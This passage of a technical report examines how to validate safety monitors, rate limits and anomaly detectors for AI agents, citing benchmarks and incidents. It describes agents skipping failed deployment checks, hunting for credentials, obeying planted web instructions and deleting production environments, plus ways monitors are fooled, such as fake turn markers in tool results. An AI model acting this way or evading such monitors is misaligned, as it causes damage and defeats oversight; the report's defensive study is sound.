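| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

The tool-call check did better for three of the agents, but the text check did much better for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Verma and colleagues attribute the Sonnet result to the model's tendency not to call the tool when it refuses in text. They found only one run in 1,600 where an unguarded agent refused in text and acted anyway, far fewer than Cartagena and Teixeira's results would suggest. A text filter can therefore work on an agent whose text matches its actions, but the result applies only to that agent, so the team needs to repeat the comparison after a model upgrade.

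### Testing the explanations against each other

The chat guards may have missed harmful content because the format was unfamiliar, they judged only the last turn, their input was cut short, or they were never given the relevant definition of harm.

Some direct evidence supports the format explanation. Pham and colleagues found that an input's nearest neighbour in Qwen3Guard's internal representation was another version of the same case only 3% of the time, rising to 43% after training on several formats. Before that training, the guard had evidently been grouping inputs by something other than the underlying case. But the rewritten traces were also much longer than the original prompts and contained new events, so format was not the only difference. Llama Guard 3's perfect score on leaked personal details also came from traces full of structured tool calls, so the format alone does not prevent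 detection.

Judging only the last turn certainly hurt some guards on ATBench. *AgentDoG* used the standard prompts for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which limit the verdict to the last message, so "safe" was the correct verdict on any unsafe run that ended with a harmless message. ShieldGemma had a bigger handicap because its context window holds only 8,192 tokens. *AgentDoG* therefore split each trajectory into turns and counted only the verdicts on turns that began with a user's message. Most agent steps respond to a tool result, and unsafe steps among these could not affect the outcome.

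*TraceSafe* shows that this explanation is incomplete. Its traces stop at the edited step, so a bad tool call comes last in the input, yet Llama Guard 3 still missed nearly all the bad calls outside two categories, leaked personal details and leaked API keys.

Truncation explains little of the results in these benchmarks, apart from its indirect effect on ShieldGemma. Trajectories in the newer ATBench average about 3,950 tokens, well within the limits of most guards. Transcripts from a real coding agent can be much longer, so truncation could easily become the main problem there, and these benchmarks would not reveal it.

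That leaves the definition of harm, which fits the pattern in *TraceSafe* best, and another result from the study supports this. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a general model, for a plain verdict of safe or unsafe, it flagged 86% of the harmless traces. When they gave it a list of named risk categories to sort traces into, it flagged 16% of the harmless traces and still classified 83% of the unsafe ones correctly. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, with false alarms falling only from 61% to 58%, so a clearer definition doesn't help every monitor.

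### Separating a wrong policy from a weak guard

A vendor could reasonably object that a recall of 6.8% on ATBench does not fairly measure Llama Guard 3, because many of the benchmark's failures fall outside a chat policy. Agent benchmarks also differ in what they count. *TRACE* (2026) notes that many tool-safety datasets test whether a tool call obeys explicit rules, while its own labels cover broader evidence of risk, such as gradual drift from the user's intent.

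The objection is partly right, and ATBench's design allows a rough estimate of how much it explains. The benchmark has 14 types of failure in roughly equal numbers. Five concern what the agent writes, such as offensive content, malicious code or leaked private information, and the other nine concern how it behaves. If a chat policy covered only those five types, it would apply to about 89 of the 250 unsafe trajectories. Llama Guard 3 flagged 17 trajectories in total, so its recall on those 89 was at most 19%. A narrower policy, covering only offensive content, instructions for illegal acts and malicious code, would apply to about 54 trajectories, and the maximum recall would be 31%. Both figures are far below the 93.1% in Meta's record, so a mismatch in policy can't account for all of Llama Guard 3's misses. It could account for most of Llama Guard 4's, because that model flagged 41 trajectories,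 which would allow a recall of up to 76% under the narrower policy.

An experiment could separate the two causes properly. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) treats openly harmful content and unsafe tool use as two parts of the monitoring problem, and a test set can be divided in the same way. For the first group, the team takes 200 harmful cases from the guard's own record and has a program place the same text inside tool calls, for example as the contents of a file that the agent writes. The harm and its label stay the same. The second group consists of 200 agent failures outside the old policy, including overeager actions. The guard judges both groups twice, once under its own policy and once under a policy written for agents. Invented results might look like this:

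| Cases | Recall in chat | Recall in tool calls, old policy | Recall in tool calls, agent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content from the old record | 93% | 75% | 74% |
| Overeager actions and other agent failures | n/a | 5% | 45% |

Policy does not explain the 18-point loss in the first row. The estimate of that loss is fairly precise because the same 200 cases appear in both formats. If the guard lost 40 cases and gained 4, the 95% interval runs from 12 to 24 points. In the second row, the new policy recovers 40 points, so the low score was largely due to the old policy's definitions. The 55% that the guard still misses would need another explanation, such as a failure to recognize what the commands do.

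The team should also run safe trajectories under both policies, because a new policy could raise recall just by making the guard flag nearly everything. Some guards have fixed categories and can't take a new policy. For those, only the first row is available, and the team should assume the guard gives no useful coverage of agent failures unless a test shows otherwise.

### False alarms on legitimate work

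Published false alarm rates for agent monitors range from 0%, for three of the chat guards on ATBench, to 100%, for the small general model Qwen3-1.7B on the harmless traces in *TraceSafe*. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.5% of those traces, Google Cloud's commercial guardrail flagged 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini flagged 83%. Verma and colleagues report rates of 2.0% for their text check and 2.2% for their tool-call check, and the checks did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

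Switching from a chat guard to a general model can replace one kind of error, missing unsafe traces or flagging harmless ones, with the other. When asked only whether a trace was safe or unsafe, the best monitor in *TraceSafe* had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on unsafe and harmless traces) of about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 did far better on ATBench, but the two benchmarks define harm differently and use different prompts. A team can't use either benchmark to predict how the same model would perform on its own traffic.

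False alarms accumulate over an agent's run, and each one can do more damage than in a chat, where it spoils one answer. Blocking an agent in the middle of a migration can leave the work half done or prompt the agent to look for another way to get the same result. A team therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate per run as well as per action, using its own agent's ordinary tasks.

### Presenting a trajectory to a chat classifier

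A fair test starts with the input. Since many chat guards judge only the final message, the proposed action should come last, with the evidence needed to judge it in front. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives its guard the user's request, the history of the interaction and the candidate action. The guard then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the action itself is safe. For step 4 of the billing example, an input on the same lines could look like this:

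| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | An action is unsafe if it changes or deletes data that the user did not ask the agent to change |
| User's request | Get the billing tests to pass |
| Earlier steps | Test run failed, with no connection to the test database; search found `DB_PASSWORD` in `deploy/production.env`; that file holds the address and password of the live database |
| Action to judge | Shell: `DB_ENV=production pytest tests/billing` |

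The tool's name and complete arguments should appear exactly as the agent wrote them. A placeholder can replace the password, as long as the guard can still tell that the agent obtained one. If the test set-up contains the code that empties the invoice table, the input should include that code, because without it even a careful human reviewer might approve the command.

Chat guards' prompts usually have places only for a user and an assistant, so the team must decide where to put tool results. Entering a result as the assistant's words may cause the guard to attribute a web page's text to the agent, while leaving it out removes evidence of an attack. A sensible default is to put the result on the user's side with a clear label, and to test that choice against the alternatives. The software must also neutralise any text in a tool result that resembles the guard's own turn markers. Otherwise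 an attacker could plant a fake final message, which a guard that judges the last message would evaluate instead of the real one.

Checking each action this way lets a last-turn guard cover the whole run, which counts as flagged if any action is flagged. However, for a run of nine equally long steps, checking every step with its full history takes about five times as many tokens as reading the run once. The multiple is much larger for long coding sessions, so the team will need to limit how much history the guard reads at each step.

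The window should always keep the policy, the user's request and any limits the user has set, then add as many recent steps as fit. Keeping only the latest tokens is a poor choice because it drops the authorisation first. Tian and colleagues improved detection by up to 13% with summaries made in stages, but a summary can leave out a crucial line, so it needs its own test. The team should log how often the window drops something and report recall separately for those cases.

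With the input fixed, the team can change one thing at a time and run the same cases again:

| Change | What a drop or rise in recall would show |
|---|---|
| Add five harmless steps after the unsafe action | How far the guard depends on the last turn |
| Convert the action from JSON to a shell command or plain text with a program | How far it depends on format |
| Replace the guard's policy with the agent's policy | How much of the low recall comes from the definition of harm |
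| Show only the action, then the last 5 steps, then the whole run | How much history it needs |
| Remove the user's request but keep the agent's reasoning, then do the reverse | Which of the two it relies on |
| Leave out the tool results | Whether it uses evidence from outside the agent's own text |

Evaluators should also test each change on the safe cases, since many changes will affect both error rates. The test of the agent's reasoning deserves particular attention because Tian and colleagues found a few runs in which the monitor flagged a harmful action without the reasoning but passed it when the reasoning was included. A monitor that relies mainly on the agent's own account will fail when that account is wrong.

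A monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing are useful baselines. A guard passes only if it clearly beats both on the team's chosen measure. The team should also save the guard's scores, not just its verdicts. Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms in 250 safe trajectories, which suggests that its threshold could be lower. If the unsafe trajectories it missed still scored higher than the safe ones, a lower threshold would catch some of them without retraining, but no threshold will help if the scores overlap completely.

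## Testing rate limits and anomaly detectors on agent activity

Rate limits and anomaly detectors mostly ignore the wording of a request, so the unfamiliar formats and last-turn prompts that make chat guards less accurate affect them little. But their results on human traffic depend on how often, how fast and at what hours people work, all of which are different for agents.

### How a rate limit counts

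A token bucket holds permits up to a fixed capacity. Each request uses one permit, new permits arrive at a steady rate, and the limiter rejects any request that finds the bucket empty. (Engineers call the permits tokens, which is confusing when the limit applies to a model's text tokens.) With capacity $C$ and $r$ new permits per second, an agent that starts with a full bucket can get at most

$$C + r\,t$$

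requests through in $t$ seconds. A limit of "30 requests a minute" may mean a capacity of 30 and a new permit every two seconds, in which case 60 requests can pass in the first minute. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), which schedules fleets of agents, derives the same bound for text tokens.

A sliding-window rate limiter keeps a list of request times. When a request arrives, the limiter drops all times more than 60 seconds old and counts the rest. If the count is below the cap, it lets the request through and adds its time to the list. Otherwise, it rejects the request or, as in the *HiveMind* (2026) scheduler for concurrent agents, holds it until the oldest entry expires.

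Suppose an agent sends two requests a second for a minute under each kind of limit:

| | Token bucket, capacity 30, one permit per 2 seconds | Sliding window, 30 per 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First rejection | After about 20 seconds | After 15 seconds |
| Requests admitted by then | About 40 | 30 |
| Afterwards | One request passes every 2 seconds | Nothing passes until second 60 |
| Admitted in the first minute | About 60 | 30 |

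A person who sends a request every four seconds would never notice whether a rate limit uses a fixed or a sliding window, so a test on human traffic could easily miss the difference. The algorithm's name is not a reliable guide either. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, calls its rule "fixed-window", which usually means a count that resets at set times. But its formula counts the requests accepted in the period just before each new one, which is a sliding window.

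Whether rejected requests count toward a rate limit rarely matters for people. OpenPort counts only accepted requests. If a sliding window also counts rejections, an agent that keeps retrying twice a second will never bring its count below the limit of 30 and will be locked out until it stops.

### A human percentile as a limit on agents

Suppose a company measures how many requests each employee sends to an internal database service per active minute. In 99.9% of those minutes the count is 30 or less, so the company sets a sliding-window limit of 30. An employee with 200 active minutes a day will exceed it in about one minute a week, which is rare enough not to bother anyone.

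The company then gives its employees agents. At the median gap of 8.4 seconds that Arya and colleagues measured for Deep Research, one agent makes about seven calls a minute:

| Activity in one minute | Requests | Harmful? | Result under the limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy employee | 30 | No | All pass |
| One agent | 7 | No | All pass |
| Five subagents working for one employee | 36 | No | About 6 rejected |
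| Twenty subagents working for one employee | 143 | No | About 113 rejected |
| One command that empties the invoice table | 1 | Yes | Passes |

With five subagents, the share of minutes with a false alarm rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Some agents would exceed the limit even without subagents, since one request per second is twice the allowance. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites another set of traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests was close to zero, because the agent's software sends each request as soon as it has processed the last response.

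Raising the limit to 150 would let all of this harmless work through, but neither that limit nor a limit of one would stop the destructive command. Setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile controls the false positive rate on the people the company measured, but it is not evidence of recall. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which an AWS coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The number of requests in such a deletion is almost useless for judging the damage.

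Rate limits are still useful against harm that takes many requests, such as password guessing, and they can slow down a mistake. An agent that deletes 10,000 records one request at a time would need over five and a half hours under a limit of 30 requests a minute, perhaps long enough for someone to notice. Under the raised limit of 150, it would need about 67 minutes.

The company could also limit a quantity more closely tied to damage, such as the number of rows deleted. With a cap of 500 per task, a single command that emptied a table of 10,000 invoices would exceed the limit. A database can count the affected rows inside a transaction and roll back the deletion before committing it. Other useful quantities are money spent, messages sent to outsiders and permissions changed. A team can also count a monitor's verdicts, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it limits repeated denials.

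### Whose requests count together

A count needs an owner as well as a unit. For one person at one keyboard, the person, the account, the session and the network address usually lead to much the same count. An employee with twenty subagents gets very different limits depending on which of them the company chooses:

| The count belongs to | Effect on 20 subagents at 7 calls a minute each | Main weakness |
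|---|---|---|
| The API key or organisation | All share one allowance of 30 | One runaway agent blocks its siblings and any people on the same key |
| Each subagent | Each stays far below 30 | The total allowance grows to 600, and starting more subagents raises it further |
| Each network address | Depends on where the subagents run | Cloud agents may share an address with strangers or use many addresses |
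| The person who started the work | All share one allowance of 30 | The person's identity has to travel with every call |

Published designs differ on which agents share a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one token limit for all agents that share an API key, while *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) gives each agent its own bucket. OpenPort counts by key and network address together, so subagents on separate machines would get separate allowances. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), tying quotas to an authenticated identity makes it easier to hold someone accountable but adds management work, and coordinating limits across agents, tools and tasks remains an open problem.

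A sensible arrangement is a small cap on each agent, which stops one caught in a loop without affecting the others, and a larger cap on everything agents do for one person. Both caps depend on the logs, which should record the person, the session, the agent, the parent agent that started it and the credential it used for every tool call. Agents often lack an identity of their own. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a paper from a security vendor, describes how they act through service accounts, API keys or users' tokens, so each action is logged under whichever credential the agent used at that step. If the logs omit the parent agent, nobody can later work out which of twenty subagents ran a command.

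GitHub (2026) reported that a rate-limiting bug disrupted its Copilot coding agent, which works on users' code in the cloud, on 9 April 2026. When one installation (roughly, one customer's connection to the service) triggered a rate limit, the bug applied that limit to all users. A client update had also increased requests to an internal endpoint three- to fourfold, which used up the limit faster. The failure delayed about 84% of requests for new agent sessions, in four waves. Waits that normally lasted 15 to 40 seconds reached 54 minutes, and about 22,700 workflow creations were delayed or failed.

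In a related incident later that day, a caching bug kept the service rate-limited after the limit's window had ended. According to GitHub's availability report for April (2026), engineers detected the problem within 15 minutes, switched off the faulty cache and gave each installation its own credentials.

The cap might have been reasonable for one installation, so these incidents don't show that it was too low for agents. A load test with a single customer would have passed, because a global limit and a per-customer limit behave identically for one customer. The traffic surge has a separate implication for validation records, because a software release multiplied the requests with no reported change in what users were doing.

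GitHub also had the opposite problem that month, because its limits counted requests too narrowly. On 27 April, anonymous scrapers used more than 600,000 network addresses to stay under its public API limits, and up to 65% of searches timed out or returned errors for part of the day. Each address could look harmless on its own, even though the requests carried matching information about the actor behind them. GitHub doesn't say whether AI agents were involved, but a limit that counts each subagent separately has the same weakness.

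### Limits that nobody removed

Even a correctly scoped limit can become outdated. In January 2026, GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* explained why logged-out users had received "too many requests" errors while browsing normally. Engineers had added emergency rules during past attacks, based on patterns common in the abusive traffic. The rules stayed in place after the attacks, and some legitimate requests matched them.

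The system blocked every request that matched both a suspicious technical fingerprint and a second rule specific to GitHub. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of requests with the fingerprint also matched the second rule. Wrongly blocked requests made up about 0.003% to 0.004% of all traffic, but this rate does not predict how often the system would block a new agent. If all of an agent's ordinary requests matched both rules, the system would block every one, and the overall rate would barely change as long as few people used the agent.

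GitHub found the problem through complaints on social media. Engineers then had to trace the blocks through several layers of infrastructure whose logs used different formats. A blocked agent is less likely to prompt such complaints, because its user may only learn that the task failed. GitHub now treats emergency rules as temporary by default and requires a documented decision to make one permanent. Before putting agents behind its existing limits, a team should list every rule that can return this error, with its reason and an expiry date, and remove any whose reason no longer applies.

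### What an agent does after a rejection

A person who gets a "too many requests" error waits and tries again. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested whether agents do the same. They replayed tasks from a function-calling benchmark up to a chosen tool call, made the call fail and let the agent continue. Each of five OpenAI models ran 24 rate-limit scenarios three times with each version of the error text. An agent counted as recovered if it completed that part of the task correctly.

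| Error text | Recovery |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

Most agents ended their turn after the message "Wait before retrying," which GitHub's server uses. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, recovered in 11% of its trials. The vague first message worked much better than the accurate second one, probably because it gave the agents no reason to stop. In a survey of 150 widely used tool servers, Xu and Wu found 30 rate-limit messages with advice on what to do next. Twenty said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

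The agents in this experiment could only call the tools provided for the task, which didn't include a clock or terminal. They had no direct way to wait, so a coding agent that can run `sleep 30` may do better. The experiment also didn't enforce any delay, so the repeated call succeeded immediately. The 88% therefore measures how often agents retried, and a real rate limiter might reject many of those retries for coming too soon.

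A false alarm in a validation record can mean a failed task for an agent but only a short wait for a person, and how much it disrupts the agent depends on the wording of the message. Software around the agent can avoid the problem by handling the wait itself. HiveMind's proxy reads the remaining quota from the provider's responses and pauses agents before they reach the limit. Under OpenPort, servers should tell clients when to retry, and clients should wait longer after each failure. Clients should also reuse an identifier when they repeat a write, so that a delayed retry can't place the same order twice.

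If the limit is meant to stop suspicious activity, however, automatic retries let the agent resume it. The team should decide whether each limit should pause the agent or stop it, and write the error message to match.

### Replaying agent logs through a rate limit

To test a rate limit, the team replays a few weeks of logged agent requests, in order and with their original timestamps, through a copy of the limiter with production settings. The team records the share of agent runs with at least one rejection alongside the same share for human sessions. A team without agent logs can collect some by running the agent on a set of routine tasks with the limit switched off.

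A replay is accurate only up to the first rejection in each run. After that, a real agent would have waited, retried or given up, and might never have sent the remaining requests in the log. The team should rerun a sample of the rejected runs live in a sandbox, with the real error message, and measure how many tasks the agent still completes. A limit that rejects requests in 10% of runs is tolerable if the agent waits and finishes nearly all of those tasks, but it is a serious problem if most of them fail.

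Some changes to the logs test specific weaknesses:

| Replay | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent runs | Rejections in a much larger share of runs than of human sessions |
| The same runs with four times as many requests to one endpoint | A routine client update would stop most work |
| One customer over the cap and another well below it | The second customer gets rejections, or the first still gets them after the window has ended |
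| One large export split among 20 subagents, then among 20 addresses | The total amount admitted grows with the number of subagents or addresses |
| An ordinary run with one destructive call added | The call passes |

Almost any request limit will fail the last replay. The test is still worth running, because the record will then explicitly show a recall of zero for such calls. Harm that appears only in the combined activity of many agents needs separate test cases.

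### How a behavioural baseline is built

An anomaly detector builds its baseline from activity collected over a training period. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* lists typical features, such as where a person logs in and how long they spend in each application. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by an Exabeam executive, adds data usage and administrative actions. In an example from Splunk's *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA) For Enterprise Security*, an employee who normally opens 20 files a day downloads 2,000 at 3 a.m., which triggers an alert.

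*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combines several checks on user activity. A moving average tracks each user's usual log-ins and downloads. An isolation forest, which scores records by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, is used to find unusual combinations of features among people in the same role. The framework also compares a user's data exports with those of colleagues and lowers the risk score when activity is regularly timed.

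These methods were imperfect for people too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that people's habits change, that a model trained at one company rarely transfers to another, and that detectors produce far more false positives than analysts can review. Agents add a different problem, because several of the regularities behind the baseline may disappear:

| Regularity in human activity | What a break suggests | What happens with agents |
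|---|---|---|
| Working hours | A stolen account | Long or scheduled runs continue at night |
| Human pace | A script | Calls follow each other without time for reading or typing |
| Mouse and keyboard movement | A bot | Tool calls through an API involve none |
| One session at a time | A shared password | Subagents work in parallel |
| Familiar devices and places | An intruder | Cloud agents connect from data centres |

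Each of these breaks used to be informative because legitimate users rarely caused it. Once legitimate agents cause it daily, an alert on it mostly identifies agents. The discount for regular activity could also make the detector miss real threats, since an agent that copies out one file every ten seconds acts very regularly.

The change is uneven, though. In *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, Pogorelec (2026) reports data from the bot-detection vendor DataDome on Muse, Meta's personal agent. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery addresses, but the daily pattern still resembled that of human users, which makes sense if people start most of the tasks themselves. A team should therefore check its own logs for each regularity before removing it from the detector. Pace is probably the least reliable one. Bollinger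 and colleagues rate continuous, inhuman pace as a low-value signal because it is easy to imitate.

### Agents in a person's baseline

When an agent works under someone's account, its activity becomes part of that person's baseline. Suppose the detector keeps a moving average in which each new day counts for a tenth:

$$m_n = 0.9\,m_{n-1} + 0.1\,x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is the number of files opened on day $n$, and $m_n$ is the baseline after that day. The detector raises an alert when a day's count is more than five times the baseline. An employee who opens 20 files a day starts using an agent, and the account now opens 2,000:

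| Day with the agent | Baseline at the start | Alert above | Files opened | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 218 | 1,090 | 2,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 396 | 1,981 | 2,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 557 | 2,783 | 2,000 | No |
| 31 | 1,916 | 9,580 | 2,000 | No |

After three false alarms, the alerts stop. The detector can now miss a large theft, though the team could easily think it has adapted well. Suppose someone steals the employee's password on day 31 and downloads 2,000 files. The day's total is 4,000, less than half of what would trigger an alert. Before the employee started using the agent, the same theft would have been 20 times the alert level. If the employee stops using the agent after a month, the detector will still miss thefts of this size for about two weeks while the average comes down.

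Freezing the baseline would keep the theft detectable in principle, but it would also produce alerts every day the agent runs, and analysts would soon ignore them. Merging accounts can spread the problem. IBM notes that many tools combine a person's accounts into one identity, which helps when an attacker moves between applications. If the tool also merges in the agent's service account, a previously clean baseline will include the agent's work.

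The better remedy is to give each agent its own identity and baseline, as Microsoft's Entra service does. That works for a long-lived agent with a consistent task. A subagent that exists for four minutes has no history, so the detector has to compare it with earlier subagents of the same type and task. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports a vendor's findings that agents top companies' spending plans for behavioural security, while many teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity is.

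The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) cites figures from the security vendor Intezer showing that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Only 5.8% of the alerts were genuine risks, a precision of about one in 17. The figures don't include the amount of agent activity, so the rise may just reflect wider use of agents. They also don't show how many genuine risks were missed.

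### Agents taken for people and bots taken for agents

Separate baselines help only if the detector can identify which activity belongs to an agent. On public websites, the main evidence is often the name the visiting software provides. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes recent cases from Cequence, a bot-protection vendor.

In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits claiming to come from a popular consumer agent. They were attackers' attempts to sign in with stolen passwords, and all of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Cequence's count for five industries that week had about one and a half times as many fake visits as real agent visits. A baseline for this agent built from all visits under its name would have included attack traffic.

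At a telecom company, a new stream of traffic grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitor signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while appearing to be an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic stood out when the browser was updated. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic switched almost entirely in about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator managed all the browsers. The existing detector had scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious. It could not establish whose agent this was or what the customers had authorised.

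Cequence also reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of this traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Measured against Cequence's own verdicts, the bot score's recall would be about 18%. That figure excludes attempts that both methods missed. All of these figures are vendor data from selected customers, and Cequence sells the kind of analysis that performs better in them. They are good evidence that both kinds of mistaken identity occur, but only weak evidence of how common either is elsewhere.

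Any such baseline also needs frequent updates. DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from agentic browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September. Traffic from all AI agents grew 41.5% in a quarter, so bot policies based on the previous quarter's averages were out of date.

### Baselines built from agent runs

A company that runs its own agents can avoid the identification problem and learn what is normal from their tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a baseline for two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. The system learns which tools follow which from normal runs, and splits each run into short units, such as looking up a symptom and then suggesting a department. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. A new run fails if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks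 the conditions of a familiar one, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent:

| Agent | Best model | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of the same model without TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 85.0% |
| Procurement | GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 64.8% |

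The reported accuracy is consistent with a test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, which would put the false positive rate at about 3.3% for the clinic agent and 6% for the procurement agent. If 1% of live runs were abnormal, precision would fall to about 23% and 14%, respectively. In a separate test at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order or content of an agent's steps. Liu and colleagues call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they report no false positive rate for this test.

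*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents a stricter method, a firewall called Praetor that can block a tool call before it runs. Praetor records each tool together with the three tools called before it, and permits only the transitions that occurred in normal runs. It also learns a range for each argument. If a support agent has always read a ticket, written a summary and then sent an email, Praetor blocks an attempt to send the email straight after reading the ticket, even though each call is valid by itself.

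In three structured workflows, 2.2% of attacks succeeded with Praetor, compared with 12.8% for a scanner that judges calls mainly one at a time and 79% without protection. With Praetor, attacks succeeded more often against less predictable agents, at rates of 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. Praetor also wrongly stopped 2 of 100 normal tasks, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%.

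Part of the success came from a simple allowlist, since 42% of the blocked multi-step data thefts for the customer service agent ended in a tool that the agent never used in normal work. The attacks and the normal runs came from different benchmarks, so some attacks may have been easy to separate for reasons unrelated to harm. In a harder test that reworded arguments with synonyms, 18% of attacks evaded the check on text arguments. Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments reduced this to 0.4%, if someone had listed all of those arguments.

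Both systems depend on repetition. The runs in the TraceAegis benchmark followed fixed workflows and averaged about five and nine tool calls. Coding agents, by contrast, do much of their work through the shell, and the tool's name is the same whether the command runs a test or deletes a database. In the billing example, the agent searches for a file, reads it and runs a shell command, as it would in any normal week. Only the check on arguments could catch step 4, and `DB_ENV=production pytest tests/billing` differs from the normal command by one short prefix.

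A longer history doesn't solve this. When Dang extended Praetor's history from three tools to five, the share of normal tasks that failed reached 7.1%, because many legitimate sequences had become too rare to keep. Using 5,000 training runs instead of 500 reduced that share to 0.2%. But after Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. An update with 350 newly approved sequences lowered this to 3.8%, and was estimated to take an analyst almost nine hours.

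Harmful runs can also contaminate the baseline. Praetor treats all training runs as harmless, and Dang advises collecting them in a sandbox instead of in live use. TraceAegis never discards a learned relationship between tools, so a single bad run in the history could lead it to accept that run's sequence until someone rebuilds the baseline. An agent can also do harm within its normal pattern, for instance by reading a hundred tickets in a row. Dang sensibly suggests a rate limit for that case.

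### Replaying agent logs through an anomaly detector

A fair replay keeps events in order, so the team builds the baseline from the earlier weeks and tests it on the later ones, as in real use. A random split would put near-identical runs of the same task in both halves and hide the effect of new tools and projects. During the replay, the detector should update its baseline exactly as it does in production, because the replay also tests whether the baseline slowly becomes contaminated.

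In the main test for a detector that monitors people's accounts, the team replays a month of an employee's own activity, adds a 2,000-file theft on the last day, and checks for an alert. It then does the same with the agent's activity included. In the example above, the detector would catch the theft in the first run and miss it in the second. Repeating both runs for a hundred employees and several sizes of theft gives two recall figures, and the difference between them is the recall lost when agents share employees' accounts. Teams whose logs don't separate agent activity from employee activity can compare employees who use agents with colleagues in similar jobs who don't.

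The team should examine the false alarms as well as count them. If the detector raises many alerts in an agent's first days and almost none later, the team should check whether the alert threshold has risen before concluding that the detector has learned the agent's normal behavior. If most of the alerts disappear when time of day, pace and network address are removed from the inputs, the detector was mainly identifying agents.

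For a baseline built from agent runs, these changes are informative:

| Replay | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Later runs of the same agent | Many normal tasks fail, especially on new projects |
| Runs after a model or tool update | Failures rise sharply and stay high until someone approves each new sequence |
| Normal runs with two dependent steps swapped | No alert, so the detector ignores order |
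| Normal runs with one harmful argument | No alert, so it relies on tool names |
| A baseline with five harmful runs mixed into the training data | The detector accepts later runs of the same kind |

When a test swaps the order of two agent actions, an alert is correct only if the order mattered, so someone who knows the task should choose which pairs to swap. The team should count failed tasks as well as blocked calls, because one wrong block can end a run. As with rate limits, a blocked agent may try another route that isn't in the log, so the team also has to test a sample of blocked runs live.

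Until these results are in, the detector can run as a shadow deployment. Optimizely's *Beyond evals* describes a system designed to learn and observe before it intervenes. The observation period should include at least one change of model or tools, because that kind of change is the most likely to break the detector's baseline.

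## Building test cases for harms that human users never produced

Replaying a log tests a filter only on things that have already happened, so a kind of harm missing from the log has no effect on measured recall. Suppose two filters each catch 930 of 1,000 harmful cases from a human log that contains no agents searching for passwords. Their validation results are identical, even though one would catch 90% of such searches and the other would catch none. If password searches made up 40% of the harm from a new agent, and both filters still caught 93% of the rest, the first filter's recall would be about 92% and the second's about 56%.

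Ten times as much human data would narrow the interval around 93% but would not distinguish between the two filters. Logs from the agent itself help more, but only if someone looks for harm in the runs that the filter passed.

### The harms that need their own cases

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, planted instructions may redirect it, or the model may be misaligned, typically by pursuing a goal of its own. In the table below, the branch, deployment, job and token examples are cases the post describes from an internal incident log, and the rest are invented.

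| Harm | Example | Evidence a filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent deletes branches on the shared server | How far the request extends |
| Overeager action | A deployment fails a check, and the agent retries with a flag that skips the check | The failed check |
| Honest mistake about effects | The agent resets a database that it takes for its own test copy, but other teams use it | Who else uses the database |
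| Guessed parameter | Told to "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name | Who owns the job, and who named it |
| Credential search | After a login error, the agent searches configuration files for other access tokens | Which credentials came with the task |
| Planted instruction | A web page tells the agent to send a file to an outside address | The user's request, and ideally the page |
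| Harm spread over steps | The agent gets write access for one chore and uses it later on unrelated files | The earlier steps and the limits of the permission |
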